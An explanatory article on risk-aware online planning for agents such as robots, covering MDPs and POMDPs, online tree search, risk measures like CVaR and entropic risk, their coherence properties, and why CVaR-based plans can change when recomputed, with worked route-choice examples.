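# Risk-Aware Online Planning: Choosing Actions with Explicit Risk Measures

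## How an agent plans while it acts, and where risk enters

Risk-aware online planning is a family of methods for choosing actions under uncertainty. The agent, such as a mobile robot or the controller of a power grid, plans its next action while it operates by looking ahead from its current situation. It compares its options by their average outcome and by how bad their bad outcomes are. The methods draw on operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence, and most are modified versions of planners that consider only the average.

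### The model the agent plans with

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, each describing the world at one moment; the actions open to the agent; transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′; and a cost c(s, a) for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) illustrates MDPs with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. A state records where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether anyone has asked for coffee. An attempt to move to the next room might work 90% of the time and leave the robot where it was the other 10%.

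A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Adding up the costs along one run gives the total cost of that run. Because the transitions are random, the same policy produces different totals on different runs, so what belongs to a policy is a probability distribution of total costs. A risk-neutral planner looks only at the mean of that distribution. It seeks the lowest expected total cost, which obeys the recursion

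V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

Here V(s) is the lowest expected cost still to come from state s. For each action, the planner adds the immediate cost to the probability-weighted average value of the possible next states, and it keeps the smallest sum. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the mean leaves out how much the total cost varies from run to run. Many risk-aware planners therefore keep the recursion but replace the weighted average with a risk measure, a function that turns a distribution of costs into one number and can give bad outcomes extra weight.

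Often the agent cannot see the state. The office robot does not know whether there is mail until it reaches the mailroom, and its sensor there makes mistakes. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and the probability O(z | s′, a) of observing z when action a has led to state s′. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every step:

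b′(s′) = η · O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The constant η makes the new probabilities add up to one. Boutilier and colleagues give the robot a sensor that reports mail with probability 0.92 when mail is waiting and 0.05 when there is none. If the robot starts 20% sure that mail is waiting, a positive report raises that figure to 82% and a negative one lowers it to 2%. A policy for a POMDP assigns actions to beliefs. Treating each belief as a state turns the problem back into an MDP, though one with infinitely many states.

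The transition probabilities combine uncertainty about the effects of the agent's own actions, as when the robot tries to move and fails, with uncertainty about exogenous events, which are changes in the world that the agent's actions do not cause. In the office example, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, whatever the robot does. If the mailbox is empty and the robot makes a move that never fails, the model contains two possible next states: the next room with no mail waiting (0.8) and the next room with mail waiting (0.2). Only these combined probabilities matter for choosing an action, and planners usually work with them directly. Driving more slowly may reduce failed moves, but nothing the robot does changes when mail arrives. Its lookahead can account for arrivals only because someone put the 0.2 into the model.

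### Planning during execution

An agent can plan offline, which means computing a policy for every possible situation before it starts to act. It can then act quickly, because it only has to look up what to do, but the computation beforehand can be slow. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) reports that offline methods often took more than an hour on large problems, and that a small change in how the environment behaves could mean recomputing the whole policy for hours or days.

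In online planning, an agent works out an action only for its current situation. In the planning phase, it starts from its current belief and builds a tree of possible futures, whose branches alternate between actions it could take and observations it might then receive. At each leaf it estimates the remaining cost, often using a rough policy computed offline. It then works back to the root, averaging costs over observations and taking the minimum over actions. In the execution phase, it takes the best action at the root, receives a real observation and updates its belief. The updated belief becomes the root of the next tree, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The agent never commits to the later steps of its plan, though it may reuse the part of the old tree that grows from the new belief to save computation.

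These trees grow quickly. With five actions and ten possible observations, each step has 50 branches, which makes 125,000 beliefs three steps ahead and more than 15 billion six steps ahead. Most online planners for large problems therefore sample possible futures. A rollout is one simulated run from the current situation, and a planner can estimate the value of an action by averaging many rollouts that begin with it. In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) use a related method in which they draw a fixed set of random scenarios and search for a policy that does well across all of them. As few as 500 scenarios were enough for some large problems, and the planner ran in real time on an autonomous golf cart among pedestrians.

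An agent that plans online has limited time, so it must act before it has looked very far ahead. A rough offline solution helps make up for this. Ross and colleagues show that if the solution's estimates are wrong by at most ε, a complete lookahead of D steps that uses them where the lookahead ends is wrong by at most γᴰε. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later costs less weight than earlier ones. At γ = 0.95, ten steps of lookahead cut the worst-case error by about 40%.

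### A short route and a detour

A robot has to carry a package across a site, and its planner compares routes by travel time. The short route takes 10 minutes, but with probability 0.04 an obstacle blocks it and the trip takes 100 minutes instead. A detour always takes 15 minutes. The short route averages 0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 13.6 minutes, so a risk-neutral planner chooses it.

The short route is a reasonable choice for a robot that runs this errand all day. It saves an average of 140 minutes over a hundred trips, including the four or so bad ones. It looks worse if there is only one package and it spoils after half an hour. The detour then takes five minutes longer than the usual trip but removes a 4% chance of losing the package. Comparing mean travel times alone gives a planner no reason to take the detour.

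A change in the robot's beliefs, as well as caution, can make it take the detour. The two routes have the same average time when the probability of a blockage is about 0.056. If news of roadworks raises the robot's estimate from 0.04 to 0.10, the short route averages 19 minutes, and a risk-neutral planner will switch to the detour the next time it plans. A risk-aware planner may choose the detour at 0.04, using the same information that leads a risk-neutral planner to take the short route.

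The example also shows that sampling can miss rare observations, which may be the ones that matter most to a planner concerned with bad outcomes. According to Ross and colleagues, a few samples are often enough, because the observations that most affect an average are likely and so turn up early. But fifty rollouts of the short route have a 13% chance of containing no blockage, and a planner that relied on such a batch would treat the route as certain to take 10 minutes, whatever risk measure it used.

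The designers and the agent can deal with the risk of this errand at three stages. When the designers formulate the problem, they can forbid the short route, set a deadline or penalize lateness heavily. While the agent selects and executes its plan, it can compare the routes by a risk measure or reject any whose chance of failure exceeds a limit. After the plan has failed and the robot is standing in front of the obstacle, it can repair the plan by turning back or calling for help.

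Risk-aware online planning belongs to the selection and execution stage, where it takes the formulated problem as given and tries to choose good actions before anything has gone wrong. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) divides risk-averse decision-making methods into three families. Distributionally robust methods guard against errors in the agent's probabilities, chance constraints cap the probability of a stated failure, and the third family builds a risk measure into the value of each action.

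### Explicit risk in online planners since 2016

Howard and Matheson published an analysis of risk-sensitive Markov decision processes in 1972, but for decades work on online planning focused on expected values.

*Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents* (Killough, Bauters and colleagues, 2016) adds a measure of risk to Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its lookahead tree through repeated rollouts and spends most of them on promising actions. In a BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent, explicit beliefs, goals and commitments determine what the agent does. The planner estimates both the mean and the variance of each action's outcomes. To account for later steps, it adds the least variance that the agent would have to accept after that action. For example, applying to join the army and applying to become an accountant carry about the same small risk, but the risks that follow differ. The planner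 returns all the actions with their ratings, and the agent picks the one with the lowest sum of expected cost and a penalty that grows with the variance and with an adjustable level of risk aversion.

They tested it on simulated robots that have to cross bridges, the narrower ones more dangerous, to reach a nuclear reactor and prevent a meltdown. Over 1,000 runs at each setting, increasing risk aversion at first raised the number of successes and lowered the total reward. Beyond a certain point successes fell too, because an overcautious robot stopped making progress towards its goal. In a second experiment, three robots set out and only one had to arrive. Robots that grew more cautious each time another one failed succeeded more often than robots with a low, fixed risk aversion, and gave up only a little reward. The evidence comes from a single invented scenario, but the finding that too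 much caution can reduce successes does not depend on much of its detail. The use of variance to measure risk is more doubtful, because variance penalises unusually quick trips as well as unusually slow ones.

In *Risk-Sensitivity in Simulation Based Online Planning*, Schmid and colleagues (2018) present RISEON, a planner that ranks its options by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over only the worst share α of outcomes. A smaller α makes the planner more cautious. They tested it on a smart-grid planning problem and a vehicle-steering task, and found that α controlled how much risk the planner took.

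Most work since then has used CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to an agent that is unsure of the transition probabilities. The algorithm searches a tree in which an imaginary adversary can shift those probabilities against the agent. In 2023 Hayes and colleagues published a tree search for agents with non-linear preferences over total outcomes, which can express risk aversion. Santos and colleagues note that it came without theoretical guarantees.

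The newest algorithms add guarantees. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) introduces two planners. The first controls CVaR inside the tree search, and the second also allows for the error in estimating rare outcomes from few samples. It plans for the worst model in an ambiguity set, a collection of probability models close to the estimated one. In January 2026, Santos and colleagues proved that a tree search with the entropic risk measure, which weights costs exponentially, converges to the right value, although more slowly as the aversion to risk increases. They describe the algorithm of Hayes and colleagues as the only earlier one of its kind, which leaves out the 2021 search for a closely related problem.

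The same month, Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, adapted three established planners for hidden states so that α = 1 gives the ordinary risk-neutral behaviour and smaller values give increasing caution. Their February paper on accelerated evaluation reduced computing time by using a faster model to discard actions that cannot be the best. *RiskZero*, also from 2026, does not need to be given a model, because it belongs to the MuZero family of programs, which learn a model of their environment and search with it. In October, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, presented two tree search algorithms that store an estimated distribution of each action's outcomes, rather than the single mean stored in a conventional tree search, and compute the CVaR from it.

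## Risk measures and what each one tells the agent to do

Let Y be the total cost of the robot's errand, here the travel time in minutes. The short route takes 10 minutes with probability 0.96 and 100 minutes with probability 0.04, while the detour always takes 15. Under the usual risk measures other than variance, the value of a cost that is known for certain is the cost itself. The detour's value is therefore 15, and the robot takes the short route whenever that route's value is below 15.

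### Variance, value at risk and conditional value at risk

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²]

The variance is 311 for the short route and 0 for the detour. A planner that minimised variance alone would accept any route with a fixed travel time, however long, so planners usually minimise E[Y] + λ · Var(Y), where the weight λ sets the aversion to risk. The robot switches to the detour once λ exceeds about 0.0045. This threshold is hard to judge by intuition because λ converts squared minutes into minutes.

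Value at risk (VaR) is the cost that a run exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR(Y; α) = min { z : P(Y > z) ≤ α }

At α = 0.1 the short route has a VaR of 10, because only 4% of trips take longer than that. A planner that minimises VaR therefore takes the short route, and would do so even if the obstacle delayed the robot for a week. Once α falls below 0.04, the VaR jumps to 100 and the robot takes the detour. *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives the example of an uninsured driver with a 7.5% chance of a $2,500 accident and a 0.5% chance of a $10,000 one. The VaR at α = 0.05 is $2,500, and would be the same if the major accident cost $1 million.

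Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole of the worst share α:

CVaR(Y; α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(Y; u) du

For the driver, the more expensive accident raises the CVaR from $3,250 to $102,250. For the robot at α = 0.1, the worst tenth of trips on the short route is the 4% that meet the obstacle plus another 6% that take 10 minutes. Their average is (0.04 × 100 + 0.06 × 10) / 0.1 = 46 minutes. When α is at least 0.04, the same calculation gives 10 + 3.6/α minutes, which equals the mean of 13.6 at α = 1. Below 0.04, the CVaR is 100 minutes. The robot takes the detour at every α below 0.72.

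CVaR is often described as the average cost of the runs that reach the VaR. On the short route, the VaR is 10 minutes and every trip takes at least that long, so this average includes every trip and comes to 13.6. Averaging only the trips that take longer than the VaR gives 100. Neither matches the CVaR of 46. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) explain in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions of the tail average agree when costs vary continuously but can differ when the distribution has jumps, and some then lose the mathematical properties that make the measure attractive. This matters for planners because they often work with a limited number of discrete outcomes or samples.

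Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second formula that is often easier to compute:

CVaR(Y; α) = min over w of { w + E[(Y − w)⁺] / α }

The term (Y − w)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds w, or zero if it does not. Suppose the robot sets aside w minutes for the trip, and each minute of overrun counts as 1/α minutes. Setting aside one more minute adds a minute to the total and reduces the overrun penalty by P(Y > w)/α minutes on average, so it is worth doing as long as the chance of an overrun is greater than α. The best w is therefore the VaR. For the short route at α = 0.1, the total is 10 + 0.04 × 90 / 0.1 = 46 at w = 10, compared with 136 at w = 0 and 52 at w = 20. A planner can use this formula to estimate the CVaR from ordinary averages over rollouts without finding the VaR first. The expression is also convex in w, so a search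 cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

Conventions differ between papers, even those by the same author. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) uses costs and averages over the highest ones, while *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, also co-written by Rigter, uses rewards and averages over the lowest. The meaning of α varies even more. In *Risk averse non-stationary multi-armed bandits* (2021), α is a confidence level, typically 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99, which correspond to tail shares of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the confidence level β and use α for the threshold w.

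### Entropic risk and chance constraints

The entropic risk measure has no cut-off between the tail and the rest. It weights every outcome by an exponential of its cost and converts the result back into the original units:

Ent(Y; β) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βY)]

At β = 0.005, the exponential is about 1.05 for a 10-minute trip and 1.65 for a 100-minute trip. The short route comes to 14.5 minutes, and the robot takes it. At β = 0.01, the short route comes to 15.7 minutes, so the robot takes the detour. The switch happens near β = 0.0073. The measure approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst case as β grows.

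For small β, entropic risk is close to E[Y] + (β/2) · Var(Y). In *A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs*, Patton, Jeong and colleagues (2022) recommend this approximation where the exponentials grow too large for a computer to handle. Even at β = 0.01, it gives 15.2 instead of 15.7 for the short route, because it puts less weight on the rare long trip than the exponential does.

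A chance constraint is a limit on the probability of a stated failure:

P(failure) ≤ δ

The planner then minimises the average cost among the options that meet the limit. If failure means taking more than an hour, the short route fails with probability 0.04. The robot takes this route under a 5% limit, because its average cost is lower than the detour's, but must take the detour under a 1% limit. Applying the limit to a mission of many steps requires specialised algorithms.

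The 5% limit is the same condition as VaR(Y; 0.05) ≤ 60, so it also treats a 61-minute trip and a 600-minute trip the same. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) considers chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as collisions, but unsuitable where the size of the loss matters. Limiting CVaR instead gives a stricter rule, because CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level. At α = 0.05, the short route has a CVaR of 82 minutes, so a one-hour limit on CVaR forbids it, although the 5% chance constraint permits it.

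### Which properties a risk measure should have

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for measures of financial risk and called a measure that has all of them coherent. For a risk measure ρ applied to costs Y and Y′, they are:

- Monotonicity: if Y ≤ Y′ in every outcome, then ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(Y′). An option that never costs more is never riskier.
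- Translation invariance: ρ(Y + c) = ρ(Y) + c. A certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kY) = k · ρ(Y) for every k ≥ 0. Doubling all the costs doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Y + Y′) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(Y′). Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity |
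|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus weighted variance | no | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no |

The failure of monotonicity is the most damaging. Majumdar and Pavone describe two controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but with λ = 1 its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the second. The measure is translation invariant, because adding a constant to every cost raises the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged, but Majumdar and Pavone mistakenly list this among the properties it lacks.

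To see how VaR breaks subadditivity, suppose two robots each carry a package along their own short route, and obstacles appear independently. At α = 0.05, each trip has a VaR of 10 minutes, for a total of 20. But the chance that at least one robot meets an obstacle is 7.8%, which is more than α, so the VaR of their combined time is 110 minutes. A planner that checked each robot's VaR separately would miss this risk. The CVaR of the combined time is about 113 minutes, well below the 164-minute sum of the separate CVaRs.

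### Whether robots need coherent measures

Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's risk measure should meet these four requirements and two more. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit large enough to cover the costs a robot may cause. If one self-driving car costs less than another in both sunshine and rain, its deposit should not be larger. Adding a fixed fee to the costs should raise the deposit by exactly that fee, and changing the currency should only rescale the deposit. Two robots together should need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly. The two additional requirements are that the deposits add up exactly when two costs always rise and fall together, and that the deposit depends only on the probability distribution of the costs.

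The mean, the worst case and CVaR meet all six requirements. A theorem from mathematical finance shows that every measure that meets them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, so a designer who accepts the requirements only has to choose the weight for each level. This result depends on the assumption that all costs are sums of money.

Positive homogeneity is harder to defend when the costs are minutes or damage. At β = 0.005, a robot using entropic risk takes the short route. If the site were twice as large and every trip took twice as long, the short route's entropic risk would be 31.3 minutes, against 30 for the detour, and the robot would switch. A robot whose battery lasts two hours has good reason to be more careful on the larger site, because it can survive a trip of 100 minutes but not one of 200. The agency would still call the switch inconsistent. Changing the units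 from minutes to seconds need not alter any choice, because the designers can divide β by 60. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe the convex risk measures, a wider class that includes entropic risk. This class drops positive homogeneity and replaces subadditivity with the weaker condition that the risk of a mixture of two costs must not exceed the corresponding mixture of their risks.

Subadditivity has critics in finance too. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that merging two banks can create extra risk. Similarly, two robots in a narrow corridor may block each other, which makes their joint cost higher than the sum of their costs when each operates alone. Subadditivity bounds only the risk of that sum, so it gives no assurance that sending both robots is safe. Majumdar and Pavone raise a different doubt, using a humanoid robot that is penalized separately for leaning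 and for looking away from its target. The robot cannot carry out the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

A more basic objection is that an agent may not need a risk measure. In expected utility theory, the agent assigns a disutility u(Y) to each total cost Y and minimises the average of u(Y). If u rises faster than the cost, the agent avoids risk. Suppose every minute counts as one unit and losing the package counts as L more. The short route then averages 13.6 + 0.04L, and the robot takes the detour if L is greater than 35. This approach requires someone to decide how many minutes losing the package is worth, instead of choosing a tail share.

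Petrik and Ghavamzadeh list three drawbacks of expected utility: it does not explain how people behave, the utilities are difficult to elicit, and it complicates optimisation. The first matters little for a robot, which does not have to copy people's choices. Preferences are indeed difficult to elicit, but the same difficulty applies to α. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the robot behaves cautiously can turn into "cost function hacking".

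Unlike CVaR, expected utility also satisfies independence, which means that adding the same chance of the same outcome to two options never reverses the preference between them. Suppose the robot must commit to a route before a coin toss decides whether the errand goes ahead, and a cancelled errand takes no time. If the errand were certain, the short route would have a CVaR of 17.2 minutes at α = 0.5, and the robot would take the detour. With the coin toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the half in which the errand goes ahead, so the short route's CVaR is its ordinary mean of 13.6 minutes, and the robot commits to the short route. If the errand then goes ahead, the robot would prefer the detour, which is one way a plan based on CVaR can change when the robot recomputes it. Entropic risk does not have this problem, because minimising it is the same as minimising the average of exp(βY),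 which is an expected disutility.

Monotonicity therefore seems reasonable to require of any planner, while whether the scaling and addition rules are reasonable depends on the possible losses. Expected utility is the more direct method when the designers can assign a numerical value to failure. CVaR is useful when they cannot do this but can specify what fraction of runs, counted from the worst, concerns them.

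### Caution as distrust of the model

CVaR has a third formula, its dual form, in which the agent plans with a pessimistic version of its own probabilities:

CVaR(Y; α) = max { E[ξY] : 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α, E[ξ] = 1 }

Here ξ is a weight that multiplies the probability of each outcome. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights to maximize the average cost. It can't make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it is under the model, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. For the short route at α = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of a blockage from 0.04 to 0.4, and the average becomes 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 minutes, which is the CVaR. At α = 0.72, it can raise the probability only to 0.056, where a risk-neutral planner is indifferent between the two routes.

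*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) used this formula to connect CVaR with errors in the model of a Markov decision process. An agent that minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 also protects itself against a model that understates the chance of bad outcomes by up to a factor of ten. When a run has several steps, the limit of 1/α applies to the product of the weights along the run, so the more an adversary inflates probabilities early on, the less it can inflate them later. An outcome with zero probability in the model keeps zero probability whatever the weights.

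Majumdar and Pavone note that every coherent measure can be written this way, as the worst average over some set of probability distributions. Families of risk-averse methods therefore overlap more than their names suggest. For example, a planner that minimises CVaR is also distributionally robust, with an ambiguity set determined by α. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates both risk-averse and distributionally robust planning to one model, in which an agent plans against the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

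The adversary chooses the pessimistic probabilities separately for each option, so they are not a revised belief. If one route is slow in rain and another is slow in sunshine, the planner evaluates the first as though rain were likely and the second as though sunshine were, which no single forecast would justify. The weights also magnify errors in the estimates. If the true probability of a blockage is 0.05 instead of 0.04, the mean of the short route rises by 0.9 minutes, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by 9.

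### Who sets α, and what caution costs

The mathematics does not determine α. Rockafellar and Uryasev give three common choices in finance, which correspond to tail shares of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, but levels that suit a bank's reserves can make a delivery robot far too slow. At those levels, the short route's CVaR is 46, 82 and 100 minutes. At α = 0.1, the robot would accept a route that always takes 45 minutes, more than three times the short route's average. At α = 0.01, it would accept one that always takes 99 minutes to avoid a 4% chance of taking 100.

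Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risks in the same kind of task. They also expect that regulators may one day prescribe measures for self-driving cars and drones, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision did for banks in 2014, when it replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. If the designers learn the measure from people, they must still decide whether to learn from the company that runs the robot or from the customer whose only package may spoil. They can instead use the dual form to choose α. If they think the true chance of a blockage could be twice the estimated one, α = 0.5 is a natural choice.

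Whoever decides should know how much caution raises the average loss. In Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's example, the uninsured driver loses $237.50 on average. An insurance policy with a $322 premium and a $100 deductible raises the average loss to $330 but lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 from $3,250 to $422. If the policy runs for a year, the driver loses $92.50 more per year on average, while the average loss over the worst 5% of years falls by more than $2,800.

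Patton and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulations of three tasks: steering past a zone of unpredictable movement, controlling water levels in five connected reservoirs, and heating a house. They compared a risk-neutral planner with planners that used entropic risk, mean and variance, or CVaR. All of them computed a fixed sequence of actions in advance and did not replan. Greater risk aversion generally made the results less variable, and the risk-neutral planner often had the better average. In the steering task, however, the CVaR planner had both the better average and the smaller spread. Patton and colleagues suggest that the volatile results made it harder to stop the risk-neutral planner's optimisation at the right moment, so its worse average probably reflects a fault in the search and doesn't show that risk aversion can reduce variability without lowering the average. They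 leave open how to choose the right measure for a given task.

Minimising CVaR alone can make an agent more cautious than necessary. At α = 0.04, a route that usually takes 10 minutes and one that usually takes 90 both have a CVaR of 100 minutes if each has a 4% chance of taking 100, so a planner that considers only CVaR does not distinguish between them. Rigter and colleagues show that several policies can share the lowest CVaR in a Markov decision process, and that an established algorithm tends to choose an unnecessarily cautious one. That algorithm keeps guarding against the worst possible case even after a run has gone well enough to fall outside the worst share. Their method finds the lowest CVaR first and then minimises the average cost among the policies that achieve it, so the agent can take more chances when a bad result can no longer affect the CVaR. In tests on four problems,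 including a road network with journey times based on real traffic data, the method lowered the average cost every time and kept the CVaR at its optimum.

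## Why a risk-averse plan can change when it is recomputed

When a risk-neutral agent replans after each observation, its new plan agrees with what remains of the old one, provided its model is accurate and it can look ahead to the end of the task. An agent that minimises CVaR may instead prefer a different action from the one it planned, even though its original plan covered every contingency, including what it has just observed.

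Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, define a time-consistent policy as one that remains optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Policies chosen using CVaR are often not time-consistent when CVaR is a static risk measure, applied once to the total cost of the whole run.

### Computing an average backwards

The mean splits neatly over the states s′ that the agent might reach next:

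E[Y] = Σₛ′ P(s′) · E[Y | s′]

The weights P(s′) do not depend on what the agent does after reaching s′. Lowering the expected cost in one branch therefore always lowers the total, and the agent can choose the best action in each branch without considering the others. A policy built this way is optimal for the whole problem and for every subproblem. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that most other risk measures lack this property. Under them, a policy that is optimal from one state and time may not be optimal from those that follow.

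With CVaR, the weights depend on the costs. The worst fraction α of runs may include every run through one branch but only a few through another. These numbers depend on the costs in both branches, so the agent cannot evaluate either branch alone.

### A plan that reverses itself

Suppose an agent minimises the CVaR of its loss at α = 0.6. With probability 0.5 it reaches a bad state B and loses 10. Otherwise it reaches a good state G, where it can either accept a loss of 5 or take a gamble that loses nothing with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2.

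| Plan for G | CVaR from the start | CVaR on reaching G | Mean on reaching G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 | 9.17 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble | 9.83 | 3 | 1.8 |

Viewed from the start, the worst 60% of runs consist of the 50% that reach B and another 10% that reach G. If the agent plans to pay 5, the average over these runs is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 9.17. If it plans to gamble, the extra 10% are the runs in which it loses, and the average is (0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 9) / 0.6 = 9.83. The agent plans to pay because that average is lower.

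Once the agent reaches G, runs through B are no longer possible. The worst 60% of the remaining outcomes consists of the 20% chance of a cost of 9 and another 40% in which the gamble costs nothing, so the gamble has a CVaR of 0.2 × 9 / 0.6 = 3. An agent that replans at G chooses the gamble, so over many runs it follows the policy with a CVaR of 9.83, which it rejected at the start.

The agent changes its plan because it considers a different share of G's outcomes. At the start, the worst 60% of all runs include only 20% of the runs through G, so the agent in effect judges the gamble by its worst 20% of outcomes, where the cost is always 9. Once in G, it judges the gamble by its worst 60%. The reversal went the other way in the coin-toss example because the alternative there, a cancelled errand, had zero cost. Here the alternative has a high cost, and the agent becomes less cautious once it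 has avoided it.

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the designers want α to control. If they care about the worst 60% of all runs, replanning makes the result worse by 0.67. But the original plan is hard to justify from G, where it costs 3.2 more on average than the gamble. It looks better from the start only because the runs in which the gamble costs nothing fall outside the worst 60%, so their savings do not count. This is a reason to question static CVaR as an objective, as well as to be careful about replanning with it.

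### Carrying a threshold along

An agent can keep to its original plan by remembering how much it meant to spend. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, credit this approach to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. It uses the formula for CVaR in which the agent sets aside an amount w and pays a penalty for any overrun:

lowest CVaR = min over w of { w + (1/α) · min over policies of E[(Y − w)⁺] }

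For a fixed w, the inner problem is to minimise an ordinary average, so the agent can solve it backwards. It only has to include the cost so far in the state, because the overrun depends on the total cost. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes the result as a family of risk-neutral problems, one for each w, and traces this way of enlarging the state to a 1977 paper on expected utility.

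In the example, the best threshold is w = 5. In G, paying 5 causes no overrun, while the gamble exceeds the threshold by 4 with probability 0.2, an average overrun of 0.8. The agent therefore pays 5, as planned. It can replan at any step without reversing this choice, as long as it keeps the old w and subtracts what it has already spent. If it computes a new w in G, it gambles instead.

Chávez and Li turn the overrun into step-by-step costs. A step that costs c is charged f(x + c) − f(x), where x is the cost so far and f(x) = w + (x − w)⁺/α. The charges in a run add up to f(Y) − f(0) because the intermediate terms cancel. With w = 5, the agent's charge is 8.33 for the payment in B, zero for the payment of 5 in G and 6.67 for a lost gamble. The plan to pay has an average charge of 4.17, and adding f(0) = 5 gives the CVaR of 9.17. Chávez and Li prove that an optimal policy needs no randomisation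 and no memory beyond the cost so far.

This method needs more computation. The cost so far can take many values, and the planner needs a solution for each combination of state and cost. It also has to find w. The expression is convex in w for a fixed policy, but not when the agent chooses the best policy for each w. In the example, the result stays at 9.83 for every w from 0 to 4, where gambling is at least as good, then falls to 9.17 at w = 5 and rises again. A search that follows the slope would stop immediately if it started at w = 2, because the slope there is zero.

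Some problems can be solved without tracking the cost so far. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers an agent that only decides when to stop, and whose payoff depends only on when it stops and the state it is in at that time. A fixed threshold is enough because nothing accumulates before the agent stops.

### Tracking the risk level

The agent could also stay consistent by changing α. If it used α = 0.2 on reaching G, the gamble would have a CVaR of 9 and the agent would pay 5. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) compares trading strategies that limit financial losses. It cites a 2016 result by Godin that static CVaR is time consistent, under technical conditions, if α varies in the right way. Working out the right values is difficult, and the paper instead treats the static strategy as a precommitment, a plan the agent binds itself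 to follow.

For a fixed policy, the levels come from the dual form of CVaR, in which the adversary now gives each next state a weight ξ(s′), under the same limits as before:

CVaR(Y; α) = max over ξ of Σₛ′ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR(Y | s′; α · ξ(s′))

In the example, the adversary raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.83 and lowers that of G to 0.17. The weights are 1.67 for B and 0.33 for G, so the levels are 1 in B and 0.2 in G.

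In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning algorithm. It adds the current risk level to the state and works backwards to find the best action for each combination of state and level. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than an unbounded cost. A single computation also seemed to give the best policy for every initial α. The algorithm gives the right answer in the example above, and many later methods adopted it.

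Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the algorithm can fail however fine the grid. Their counterexample uses rewards, which are converted here to costs, with 100 added to each to avoid negative numbers. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states, with α = 0.5. In one state it incurs a cost of 90. In the other it can choose a certain cost of 100 or a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The certain cost gives a CVaR of 100 and the gamble gives 114, so the best possible value is 100, but the algorithm returns 96.

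The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent has a single action for the second state, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for that action. The algorithm lets the agent pick a separate action for every risk level, which amounts to choosing after the adversary has moved. If the adversary puts all its weight on the second state, the level there becomes 1 and the calculation switches to the risky action, which has a mean of only 60. The adversary's best compromise yields 96. In symbols, the algorithm computes the left side of this inequality, while the true optimum is the right side:

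max over ξ of min over policies ≤ min over policies of max over ξ

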